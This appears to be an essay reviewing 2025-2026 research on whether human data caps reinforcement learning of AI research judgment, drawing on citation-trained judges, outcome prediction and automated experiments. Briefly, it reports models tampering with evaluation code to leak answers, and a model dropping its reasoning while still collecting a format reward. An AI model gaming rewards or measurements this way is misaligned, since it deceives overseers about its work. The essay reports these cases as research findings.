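The choice of examples can also help. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) describes earlier work that kept the number of examples constant but used fewer problems, with several different solutions to each. The benefit of using varied solutions remained after reinforcement learning.

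So lost variety is probably a real cause, but the gains from preserving it are small, between about 1 and 5 points, and these methods also change other things about training. *PRISM* (2026) adds noise during training to keep a model's answers varied, and its models had a higher pass@64 than ordinary fine-tuned models both before and after reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the ordinary models' pass@64 fell in all four programming comparisons but rose in mathematics. The developers suspect this is because the programming problems differed more from the supervised examples. The PRISM models also had noise during reinforcement learning, so their higher scores afterward can't be credited to their starting point alone.

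*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion* mentions two rival explanations for the harm from overtraining. One is that long training can make a network less able to learn anything new, whatever its entropy. The other, from a separate study, is that the harm comes from the mismatch between the examples' text and the text the model writes itself. The paper also reports that two other reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and RLOO, partly hide the effect seen with GRPO, so some of the apparent cap may be due to the algorithm. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* found that its models still learned well from rewards after fitting their supervised examples very closely, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that close imitation always ruins a starting point.

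Lost variety convincingly explains why a model that has seen the same examples eight times ends up worse than one that has seen them twice. It explains less fully why Qwen3-4B did best with no examples while weaker models needed them, which seems to depend more on what the base model could already do. Where researchers have found a cap, they have usually been able to remove part of it while keeping the supervised start, by stopping supervised training earlier, using more varied examples or changing the training objective.

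## Training research judgment from human verdicts and from results

Research judgment, often called research taste, is the skill of choosing which problems, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. A program can't check these choices the way it can check the answer to a competition mathematics problem, so training judgment with reinforcement learning requires another kind of reward. Researchers have tried two. One rewards a model for agreeing with human verdicts, such as citations or a scientist's stated preference. The other rewards it for correctly predicting results, such as which of two methods scored higher in a test.

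Whether the reward is based on human verdicts or on results affects where a cap could come from. People gave AlphaStar examples of play, but the game's rules determined who won. If the reward is a human verdict, an idea that people undervalue gets little reward however often the model proposes it. In the lock example, this would be like giving 1 point for the familiar sequence and nothing for the better one because nobody recognizes it. Neither more exploration nor removing the demonstrations would help.

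### Citations as the reward

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge which of two papers has more citations. They built 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million pre-2025 papers, matching papers by field and date. The citation gap in each pair was at least 8 and at least 30% of the higher count. The model reads both titles and abstracts, writes out its reasoning and picks a paper. GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, then rewards correct picks. The human data enters only through this reward, because the model never sees an expert's reasoning.

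Tong and colleagues showed the judge every test pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the judge was right both times. A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters improved from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. On papers from 2025, after the training period, it improved from 71.7% to 83.1%.

The skill partly carried over to other fields. A version trained only on computer science papers improved from 64.4% to 70.9% on physics, about 40% of the gain made by the version trained on all fields, which reached 81.2%. The judge trained on citations also improved at predicting peer-review scores at a machine learning conference, from 76.8% to 88.5%.

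These scores measure how well the judge predicts the reception of finished papers, and they probably overstate how well it could assess whether an untested idea is worth pursuing. The main test used pairs of papers whose citation counts differed widely, by at least 32 citations and at least half the higher count. Abstracts also usually report results, which an untested idea doesn't have yet.

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge to train models that propose ideas. The model reads a highly cited paper and writes several follow-up ideas. The judge compares every idea with every other, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. In a group of eight, for example, an idea that beats five of the other seven earns 5/7.

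Three other language models, deciding by majority vote, preferred the trained 30-billion-parameter model's ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. But when Tong and colleagues repeated the training with a judge that had not learned from citations, the win rate was still 73.0%. Since 50% would mean no improvement, nearly three-quarters of the gain didn't depend on the citation data. Training may have made the ideas better, or just more appealing to language models. Nobody carried out the ideas, which Tong and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

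### Whose judgment a warm start would copy

A citation count combines the choices of many researchers, who may have quite different tastes. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict individual scientists' preferences. Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each compared 25 pairs of proposals, 15 for training and 10 for testing.

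The system first scores each proposal from 0 to 3 on six criteria, including novelty and generality. It then predicts a choice from the weighted differences between the scores, plus some rules for special cases. Suppose proposal A is one point more novel and proposal B is one point more general. A researcher who gives novelty twice the weight of generality will choose A, and one with the opposite weights will choose B, even if they agree on every score.

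Fan and colleagues describe two researchers who compared the same ten pairs and disagreed on five. A model that applied one shared taste to both researchers could match at most one of them on each of those five pairs. After learning from each researcher's own choices, the system matched both on three of the five. Its correct predictions rose from 4 to 8 for one researcher but fell from 7 to 6 for the other.

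This is an illustrative case, and adapting to individuals helped much less on average. The starting system, which represents the research community's judgment, scored 0.680 across the seven researchers on a scale that gives more weight to confident choices, and 0.693 after adaptation. With only 70 test comparisons, that difference could easily be chance.

The starting judgment had a larger effect. Fan and colleagues replaced their starting system with each of three existing judges and gave each the same 15 comparisons per researcher. The final scores ranged from 0.583 with a general-purpose judge to 0.693 with their own system, and Tong and colleagues' judge reached 0.644. The personal feedback hadn't fully overridden the initial taste, which suggests that a poor initial taste could persist when feedback is scarce. This isn't evidence of a permanent cap, because 15 comparisons is very little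 training and the method doesn't use reinforcement learning.

The "community" judgment in this experiment also comes from language models. Three of them read each proposal along with evidence about the finished work and its reception, then voted on which direction was better. A student system, given only what was known at the proposal stage, learned to predict the vote. When it made a mistake, a teacher with access to the later evidence revised the student's instructions, leaving out facts from after the proposal. A revision stayed only if it improved predictions on other examples.

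In a test with a smaller model, the student's answers matched the vote 66.7% of the time when its teacher had access to the later evidence and 53.3% when it didn't. A teacher's access to project results can therefore improve a student's judgments of projects before they begin. But the models whose votes set the correct answers had also been given this kind of evidence, so the test partly measures how well the teacher passed on their judgments.

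A warm start from pooled verdicts could also lose rare expertise. If one researcher in a hundred recognizes a valuable type of idea that the rest dismiss, a majority vote discards that researcher's view.

### How verdicts change once people try the ideas

Expert verdicts on research ideas are much less informative before the experiments than after them, according to Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They recruited 43 researchers in natural language processing and randomly assigned each one an idea written either by an expert or by an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Experts had scored these ideas before anyone tried them. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their assigned ideas and wrote short papers about them. Different experts then scored the projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

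| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas began with a clear lead on all four measures, but their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, and they lost the lead on every measure. The scores before and after were only weakly correlated in most cases, and for AI ideas the correlation for excitement was moderately negative.

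Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, so the study is weak evidence about the quality of current systems' ideas, but its evidence about reviewers is more lasting. A model rewarded for impressing these reviewers before the experiments would have learned to write more ideas like the AI ones, which the reviewers wrongly expected to work better. Citations avoid some of this problem because people usually cite finished work.

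### Learning from published results

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, trained a model on results instead. They collected pairs of methods that the same conference paper had compared on at least three benchmarks. The model was given descriptions of both methods, without the results, and had to predict which one won on more benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and added a search tool that summarizes related papers. To keep the model from recalling the answers, they included in every test pair at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended.

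Fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy from about 52% to 77% on 1,585 test pairs. The training is supervised, but the labels are experimental results rather than expert judgments, so the model can learn to predict outcomes that experts would get wrong.

To test this, Wen and colleagues asked 25 experts to judge 45 pairs within their own specialties, with five experts on each pair. The experts' majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Taking the best expert in each topic, chosen with hindsight, gives 27 pairs (60.0%). The system reached expert level on this task without expert verdicts, but 45 pairs are too few to show how far ahead it is.

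A model trained to imitate these experts would have started with almost no useful skill at the task. Individual experts agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, while five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority about 69% of the time. The experts were also often misled by mathematically complex ideas that didn't work, an error that the system avoided but an imitator might have copied.

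Human knowledge can still help a model judge research. The same fine-tuning raised GPT-3.5 only from 45.0% to 53.7%. Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 gained more because it reasons better and has read more recent research. People wrote almost all of that research. Experts' published work may therefore be much more useful to a model than their quick guesses, which took about nine minutes each.

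The system also answered 21 of 33 pairs correctly (63.6%) when the pairs were built from unpublished ideas, including some generated by AI. This test is small but important because the ideas had never appeared online.

Human judgment still affects training data drawn from published results, because researchers choose which ideas to try. If they have neglected a whole approach, the data contains no evidence that it works, and correcting a model's predictions about it requires new experiments.

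### Rewarding ideas for how well they work

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that runs such experiments automatically. A language model proposes an idea in words, the same model or another turns it into code, and a cluster of GPUs runs the code. The system then sends the measured performance back to the model that proposed the idea.

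In one task, the model had to improve the GRPO training of a small mathematics model. In the other, it had to speed up the pretraining of a small language model. People chose both problems, so the experiments test judgment about methods, not about which problems matter.

They first tried evolutionary search, which doesn't change the model's weights. In each round, the model saw earlier ideas and their results. It then had to combine the strengths of successful ideas for some new proposals and suggest something completely different for the rest. The search started with an even split between the two and gradually shifted toward combining successful ideas.

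| | Starting code | Best result from search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics accuracy | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Time to train the language model | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human mathematics result comes from students in a graduate course who had the same assignment. The human speed record comes from a public competition, where people found large improvements that ten rounds of search missed. But these searches used models from 2025, and the strongest, Claude 4.5 Opus, was still improving as the search went on.

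Reinforcement learning gave a more worrying result. Si and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with the measured performance as the reward, and its average idea improved but its best idea didn't. The model converged on a few ideas that were easy to implement, and its reasoning became shorter. One excellent research idea can be worth more than a hundred decent ones, so raising the average matters less than improving the best idea.

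The reward probably encouraged this. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, explains that an idea earned nothing if its code failed. In the language-model task, a working idea earned 1 divided by the final loss. The starting code, with a loss of 3.255, would earn 0.307, and the best idea from the evolutionary search, with a loss of 3.141, would earn 0.318. Getting the code to run was thus worth about 27 times as much as the improvement from the starting code to the best idea. An ambitious idea that often crashes would do badly under this reward even if it occasionally worked very well.

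The training also had no added stage of imitating expert researchers, so such a stage can't have caused the narrowing. Reinforcement learning can concentrate on familiar, reliable ideas without any new human demonstrations. AlphaStar's strategies also narrowed when its developers removed the standing penalty, and human data helped prevent that. This experiment doesn't show whether a varied set of expert ideas would have helped in the same way.

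Getting results also takes a lot of computing power. Each batch of ideas ran on 256 graphics processors for the mathematics task and 1,024 for the language-model task. A result is a safe reward only if the model can't tamper with the measurement. During early development, the models several times changed the code in ways that leaked the words they were supposed to predict, so Si and colleagues locked the evaluation settings and changed how the test ran.

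### Starting from an expert's idea

Human data can also enter a research system as a hint or a proposed direction, without imitation training. The 2025 execution study is a useful test of this because it randomly assigned human or AI ideas to the people who carried them out. After execution, the human ideas scored higher on every measure, including 3.97 against 3.41 overall. The difference is statistically significant if each review counts separately, but not if each idea counts once. Counting each idea once is safer because several people reviewed the same project. The study is therefore weak evidence that human starting ideas led to better research than those of a 2024 model.

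The automated experiments gave every model the same human-written starting code, so they can't show how much a human starting point matters. The language-model task would be a good way to test this. One group of agents could start from the same code, a second could also receive an expert's suggestions, and a third could start from the 2.1-minute human solution. Because people were so far ahead, the suggestions would probably help at first, and only the groups' final results could show whether human input caps performance.

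One search suggests how an expert's hint could do harm. In the mathematics task, Claude 4.5 Sonnet found early on that a simpler version of the training algorithm worked better than standard GRPO. It built on this discovery in every later round, but its best result came in round two. An expert's idea might have the same effect if it works well enough to attract most of the later attempts. But the model found this idea itself, so the problem came from how the search used a success, regardless of who supplied it.

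### The closest test of a warm start

The decisive experiment would train the same model on research outcomes with and without a prior stage of imitating experts, and compare the two versions once both had stopped improving. None of the studies above does this. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) comes closest.

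Like Wen and colleagues, they asked a model to predict which of two ideas would do better, but on a single benchmark. They trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, using reinforcement learning that rewarded it for choosing the idea with the higher score. Some versions first learned to imitate explanations of why one idea beat another. One set had 170 explanations from research papers, and the other had 2,738 written by GPT-5. The table gives the accuracy of each version, counting an answer as correct only if the model chooses the better idea in both orders.

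| Training | Main test | Other fields | Wen and colleagues' pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 72.7% | 46.0% | 65.9% |
| Explanations from papers, then reinforcement learning | 71.4% | 48.4% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5's explanations, then reinforcement learning | 68.9% | 41.1% | 56.5% |
| Supervised training on the winners, no explanations | 77.1% | 45.7% | 63.4% |

Starting with explanations from papers made little difference on the main test, where the gap of 1.4 percentage points is only 12 of 869 pairs. The version that started with explanations did slightly better on other fields and about 4 points worse on Wen and colleagues' pairs, so there is no consistent sign of a benefit or a cap. The results for other fields are weak in any case, compared with the 50% that a judge would score by tossing a coin for each pair and giving the same answer in both orders.

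GPT-5's explanations look more harmful. The model trained on them first scored lower than the one trained with reinforcement learning alone on all three tests, by about 4, 5 and 9 points. Mule and colleagues had kept only explanations that led to the right answer, but GPT-5 scored 61.1% on the main test, so many of its correct answers may have had poor reasoning behind them. Wen and colleagues saw a similar problem with GPT-4.1. Its accuracy was about 48% when they trained it on its own explanations, compared with 77% when they trained it only on outcomes.

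The explanations did help keep the model's reasoning readable. Without them, the model stopped writing any reasoning partway through training while still collecting the reward for the correct format. When Mule and colleagues penalized short responses, it repeated three or four sentences before answering. The version trained on explanations from papers kept producing coherent arguments under the same reinforcement learning algorithm. DeepSeek's first worked examples for R1 had a similar purpose. If people need to check a model's reasons before funding an experiment, this benefit could matter more than a point or two of accuracy.

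However, the explanations from papers were written after the winning method was known, so they don't demonstrate the research judgment an expert needs to choose between two untested ideas. The set of 170 is also very small, and the comparison doesn't show whether either version would have improved with longer training.

A better test could use much of the same setup. Experts would predict the outcomes of untested ideas and write down their reasons before anyone ran the experiments. One copy of the model would imitate these forecasts, including the mistaken ones, and another would skip that stage. Both would then receive the same reinforcement learning on outcomes. Wen and colleagues have already collected 222 expert predictions with written reasons, more than the 170 explanations that Mule and colleagues used. But those predictions cover only 45 pairs, and the experts' majority vote was no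 better than chance. A convincing test would need many more pairs and experts whose forecasts are good enough to be worth copying.

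## Which of these conditions hold in research

Until someone runs that experiment, the best guide is how closely research resembles the tasks where human data has already helped or hurt. Five conditions mattered in those tasks: how many trials the learner could run, how exactly its score measured success, how often it succeeded early on without demonstrations, whether success depended on what people do, and what the human data contained.

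### The number of trials

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. If a research project took one computer one day, the same number of projects would take one computer about 13,400 years. With 30,000 agents working in parallel, each with its own computer, they would take 163 days. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's most-used internal platform was running about 30,000 AI agents at a time in August 2026, all on research or engineering tasks. Much of this was presumably routine engineering, and Anthropic said that Claude wasn't yet fully autonomous in any of the work it measured.

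The limit may be the processors available for experiments, though, rather than the number of agents. An agent can write the code for an experiment, but running it takes separate processors. If the 30,000 agents had only 3,000 machines for their experiments, the projects would take four and a half years, and adding more agents would only make the queue longer.

The cost depends heavily on the size of each experiment. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, assumes that one graphics processor costs $1.50 to $3.00 per hour. At that price, a machine with eight processors costs roughly $300 to $600 a day, and 4.9 million machine-days cost $1.4 billion to $2.8 billion. A large AI company could afford this. OpenAI, for example, has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according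 to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. But if each project needed 30 machine-days instead of one, the total would be $42 billion to $85 billion.

Some experiments take well under a machine-day. Others need far more because, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out, researchers often have to test whether a new algorithm still works at a larger scale. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. If a convincing test cost $500,000, a thousandth of the spending on final runs, the remaining $4.5 billion would pay for 9,000 tests. AlphaGo Zero played that many games in about eight minutes. The true number of tests would be lower because the $4.5 billion also paid for other work, such as generating synthetic data.

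Better thinking might make up for scarce experiments, for example by designing them more carefully or running smaller ones first. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far this goes. In their model, research effort is

(γ × compute^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × labor^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

where γ is the weight on compute, labor can include AI agents, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose the two weights are equal and labor grows a thousandfold while compute stays the same. With σ at 2.58, research effort grows about 330-fold. With σ at 0.5 it doesn't quite double, and as σ approaches 0 it stops growing at all.

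Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how four AI companies changed their mix of compute and staff as prices changed between 2014 and 2024. Counting raw compute gave 2.58. Counting the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models gave −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. On these figures, a thousand times more agents could transform research or add almost nothing, depending on whether small experiments are informative enough.

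Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Both rest on 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year. They warn that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. It might even have produced the result, because the second estimate of σ comes from the effect of prices. If research compute is set at a fixed share of training compute, training compute will explain most of the variation in the data and leave little for prices to explain.

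*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists possible bottlenecks besides compute, including human labor for any part of the research that agents can't do. People's capacity to review code has already become a constraint at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

A learner that already knows a lot may need far fewer than 4.9 million trials. Wen and colleagues used 6,000 pairs of methods to raise GPT-4.1's accuracy from about chance to 77%. If each pair took two machine-days to test, 30,000 machines could produce all 6,000 results in less than a day.

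However, parallel machines can't shorten a single long trial. A game of Go took AlphaGo Zero roughly 80 seconds, and it could apply what it learned to the next batch of games. If it takes five years to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, a learner with a million machines still gets only two rounds of feedback in a decade.

### How exactly anyone can score research

Under fixed rules, a finished game of Go has the same result no matter who scores it. Peer review is much less consistent. In 2021, the organizers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent copies of the same papers to two independent committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of 882 papers (23.0%). Committees accepting papers at random at the same rate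 would have disagreed on 35.1%.

On average, each committee rejected 50.6% of the papers the other accepted and accepted 14.9% of the papers the other rejected. Acceptance is therefore a noisy but informative reward, since papers that one committee accepted were about three times as likely to be accepted by the other as papers the first had rejected.

The committees agreed least about the best papers. One chose 29 papers for talks or special attention and the other chose 25, but only three were on both lists. A model rewarded for reaching this top group would learn from decisions that a second committee would confirm only about 11% of the time.

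This noise slows learning but doesn't necessarily cap it, since a learner can average over many decisions. Averaging doesn't remove a preference that all the reviewers share. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, give the example of two committees that both choose papers by the number of references, which would make their decisions perfectly consistent but still wrong. If reviewers have to make mistakes, some inconsistency may even be useful, because it gives an occasional chance to a type of paper that most of them dislike.

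Cortes and Lawrence ran an earlier version of the NeurIPS experiment in 2014. After correcting for how generously each reviewer scored, they estimated that about half of the variation in a typical reviewer's scores came from opinions the other reviewers didn't share. They also compared the review scores with the papers' citations seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.051, with a standard error of 0.049, so it may well be zero. Among 680 rejected papers that they traced to later publication, higher scores went with more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

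Part of this difference may be a statistical effect. Accepted papers mostly have high scores, and a correlation is harder to detect when scores vary less. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality, so the result shows only that two human measures rank the better papers differently.

Citations are an even worse reward because they can come late. *Bias against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) studied papers from 2001 and counted a paper as novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had combined. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to end up among the most cited 1% in the long run, but they did worse on citations from the first few years alone. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) examined 22 million papers and found that long delays before recognition are not exceptional.

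A judge trained on citations can learn to underrate such papers. Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as the citations it can expect over all future years, but they have to train on the citations it has received so far. If a paper is still unrecognized when they collect the counts, the training label may rank it below a paper it will eventually overtake. Training then rewards the judge for making the same mistake as the field, and more data from the same short period would reinforce that mistake.

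Experiments in machine learning have much more exact scores. If two teams run the same code on the same test, they should get the same number, apart from random variation between runs. But a precise number helps only if the test measures something worth knowing, and a lot of research has no such test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR cautioned that the acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and not to messier ones.

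### Early success without demonstrations

A language model trained to pick which of two papers or methods did better doesn't need demonstrations to get its first rewards, because a random guess is right half the time.

A low starting score didn't prevent reinforcement learning from improving the weakest model that Tong and colleagues trained. When shown each pair of papers in both orders, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with about 1.5 billion parameters, picked the more-cited paper both times for only 5.3% of pairs. Independent coin tosses would manage 25%, so the model was probably choosing mostly by position. But a model that always picks the first paper still earns a reward on about half of its attempts. After reinforcement learning, with no examples of expert reasoning, Qwen's score rose to 61.9%. Llama 3.1 8B started much higher, at 46.3%, but finished lower than Qwen, at 57.9%.

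Running experiments used to be a bigger obstacle. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and tests whether it can reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. An agent that can get code to run will often have some measurable result to learn from, even if it has never seen a recording of a researcher at work.

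Discovering a new direction is harder, especially if the reward comes only after several unusual choices. Suppose a research program succeeds only if an agent makes five such choices in a row, and the agent gives each a probability of 5%. It will make all five about once in 3.2 million attempts, so 4.9 million projects would produce only one or two successes on average. An agent that copied researchers who make each choice 1% of the time would succeed once in 10 billion attempts. The better ending of the lock is hard to find for the same reason.

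Research often provides partial results, which would greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. If each correct choice produced a visible improvement, an agent with a 5% chance of making each one would need about 20 attempts per choice, or about 100 for all five. Nobody knows how often important directions give such early signs. Researchers tend to notice the directions that did, because those that didn't are more likely to have been abandoned.

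As with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, "without demonstrations" here means only that developers don't train the model further to imitate experts' decisions. Its earlier training already included papers, textbooks and arguments between scientists, so it can predict to some extent what researchers tend to try.

### Dependence on people

Researchers' opinions of a training method affect whether they adopt it, but not whether it reduces a model's error. Adoption depends on researchers' habits, just as success in Diplomacy depends on the habits of the other players. Researchers may ignore a sound result because it comes from an unfamiliar field or lacks the tests that everyone else reports. A learner can't discover these habits by running more experiments on the method itself.

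Beygelzimer and colleagues say that the NeurIPS organizers considered how much a paper would interest a broad audience when choosing which papers to highlight. A model can't predict that interest without knowing something about the audience.

Some researchers make human opinion part of the definition of good judgment. Tong and colleagues cite the philosopher David Hume, who argued that the joint verdict of qualified judges can set a standard of taste, and they treat a paper's citations as such a verdict. By this definition, a system that had learned nothing about scientists couldn't have good scientific taste. But if research judgment means skill at finding what is true and useful, human verdicts are only one source of evidence about it, and a better source could replace them.

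The two kinds of success are hard to separate over long periods. If a thousand researchers spend five years improving one of two equally promising methods and nobody works on the other, the popular method will almost certainly score higher. A forecaster who knew only which method was popular would therefore predict the result correctly. The final measurement is objective, but it partly reflects what people chose to work on.

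A company with thousands of research agents could have them develop a neglected method without persuading the rest of the field to join in, so their success would depend less on human habits. People would still decide which problems deserved the computing power, and an experiment can't settle what counts as useful to them.

### What the human record leaves out

Every decisive game of StarCraft II has a loser, so AlphaStar's replays showed failed strategies as well as successful ones. The research record is much less complete. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) examined 221 survey experiments that one program had approved and run, including unpublished ones. Studies with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than those that found no effect, and 60 points more likely to be written up. Most of the loss occurred because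 researchers didn't write up their studies, rather than because journals rejected them.

Publishing successes much more often than failures can seriously mislead an imitator. Suppose researchers try a type of idea 100 times and it works 10 times. If they publish 60% of the successes and 20% of the failures, readers see 6 successes and 18 failures, so the idea appears to work 25% of the time instead of 10%. A model that learns only from the published papers will recommend it too often. Reading more papers won't correct the error, but running the experiments would.

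Failures may go unreported more often in the social sciences than in machine learning, where a new method usually has to beat another one and the paper reports both scores. Rejected machine learning papers also often appear elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence found 680 of the roughly 1,260 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014, or about 54%, and some of the rest probably appeared under new titles. But the losing methods that papers report are usually ones that had already been published, and they rarely include ideas that failed in the first week.

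Researchers leave even less of a record of their decisions than of their results. The record of a Go game shows every move, and anyone can work out the alternatives from the position on the board. A paper shows the project that a researcher chose, but rarely the others they considered or how much money and time they had left. Reviews would supply some of this information, but in 2021 NeurIPS kept the reviews of rejected papers private unless the authors chose to release them.

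AI companies publish still less. Denain and Wu estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024 went to something other than the final training of a released model. For the Chinese AI companies MiniMax and Z.ai, over slightly later periods, they put the share at 77% and 88%. That spending includes experiments and whole models that outsiders never see. Companies can keep even their successes secret. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said the company had redacted what was driving its faster progress, partly to avoid giving others a roadmap.

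The companies' own records could be far better training data than the published literature. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitoring system analyzed more than a billion agent decisions in August. Such logs could include failed attempts, dead ends and the state of a project when an agent made each choice. But they would record a model's behavior, so they would also carry over any habits it had picked up from people.

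### Three research tasks beside the games

The table compares three research tasks with four of the games. The game entries describe the learner's situation when it had no human demonstrations.

| Task | Affordable trials | Score | Early success | Depends on human habits | Human record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Millions | Exact | Common in self-play | No | Whole games, with losses |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Millions | Exact | Almost never by chance | No | Easy to record |
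| StarCraft II | Millions | Exact | Wins in self-play, but little progress | No | Whole games, with losses |
| Diplomacy with people | Many against copies, few against people | Exact | Good against copies, poor against people | Yes | Whole games, with losses |
| Predicting which of two machine learning methods scores higher | Thousands or more, if small | Nearly exact | About half of guesses | Slightly | Many results, few early failures |
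| Choosing a multi-year direction | Very few | Late and disputed | Unknown, probably rare | Partly | Few failures or rejected options |
| Judging what a field will value | Many past cases, slow new ones | Noisy and often late | Common | Yes | Large, but favors published work |

Predicting which method scores higher is the closest of the three to Go. Small experiments use little enough compute to run in large numbers, the score comes from a measurement, and a beginner picks the right method half the time. A system that starts with wrong assumptions can keep testing them, which is how it would escape a cap caused by human data.

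The comparison with Go weakens if small experiments don't predict the results of large ones. A method can win on a small model and lose on one a thousand times larger. A learner trained only on small tests would then learn which methods work on small models, not which work on large ones, and could run very few large tests to correct itself. Experienced engineers may know which kinds of method tend to fail at scale. Companies rarely publish those failures, so imitating the engineers might teach a model something it couldn't learn from the literature or small experiments. Human data would then be valuable in research, even though the other conditions suggest a learner could do without it.

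Choosing a multi-year direction looks more like Montezuma's Revenge, because many decisions may have to go right before any reward arrives. In one respect it is harder than any of the games, because the successful game-playing programs all had more than a handful of attempts to learn from. Human experience should therefore be most useful at the start of this task. A bad habit learned from humans would also be hardest to unlearn here, because a learner that gets two results in a decade has almost no chance to find a better approach by exploring.

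One objection is that five years is the wrong unit if agents become much faster. According to The Next Web, if the present trend holds, AI systems could in 2027 handle tasks that take skilled people weeks. If agents could eventually complete a five-year program in two weeks, they could finish 130 of them, one after another, in the time people now need for one. An agent working entirely on computers could also save the state of a project, try one direction, then return and try another, much as Go-Explore restored saved positions in a game. The objection is good for mathematics and some computer science, but much weaker where researchers have to wait for a patient to recover or for a very large model to finish training. Faster work also wouldn't settle disputes over which result was more important.

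Judging what a field will value is like Diplomacy in that the answer depends on people. Reinforcement learning without information about them could settle on preferences that no human field shares. The model needs that information, but it can come from ordinary text or from the reward instead of recordings of experts making judgments. GPT-5.4 already predicted citations about as well as the model Tong and colleagues had trained for the task, presumably because it had read so much scientific writing.

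The case against this placement is that fields eventually come to value what works. If so, a system that learned only to find true and useful results would eventually predict human opinion too. The long-run citations of novel papers give this some support. But the same papers did worse in their first few years, so the system's judgments would match the field's only after a delay, and a developer who trained it on early citations would penalize it for correct judgments.
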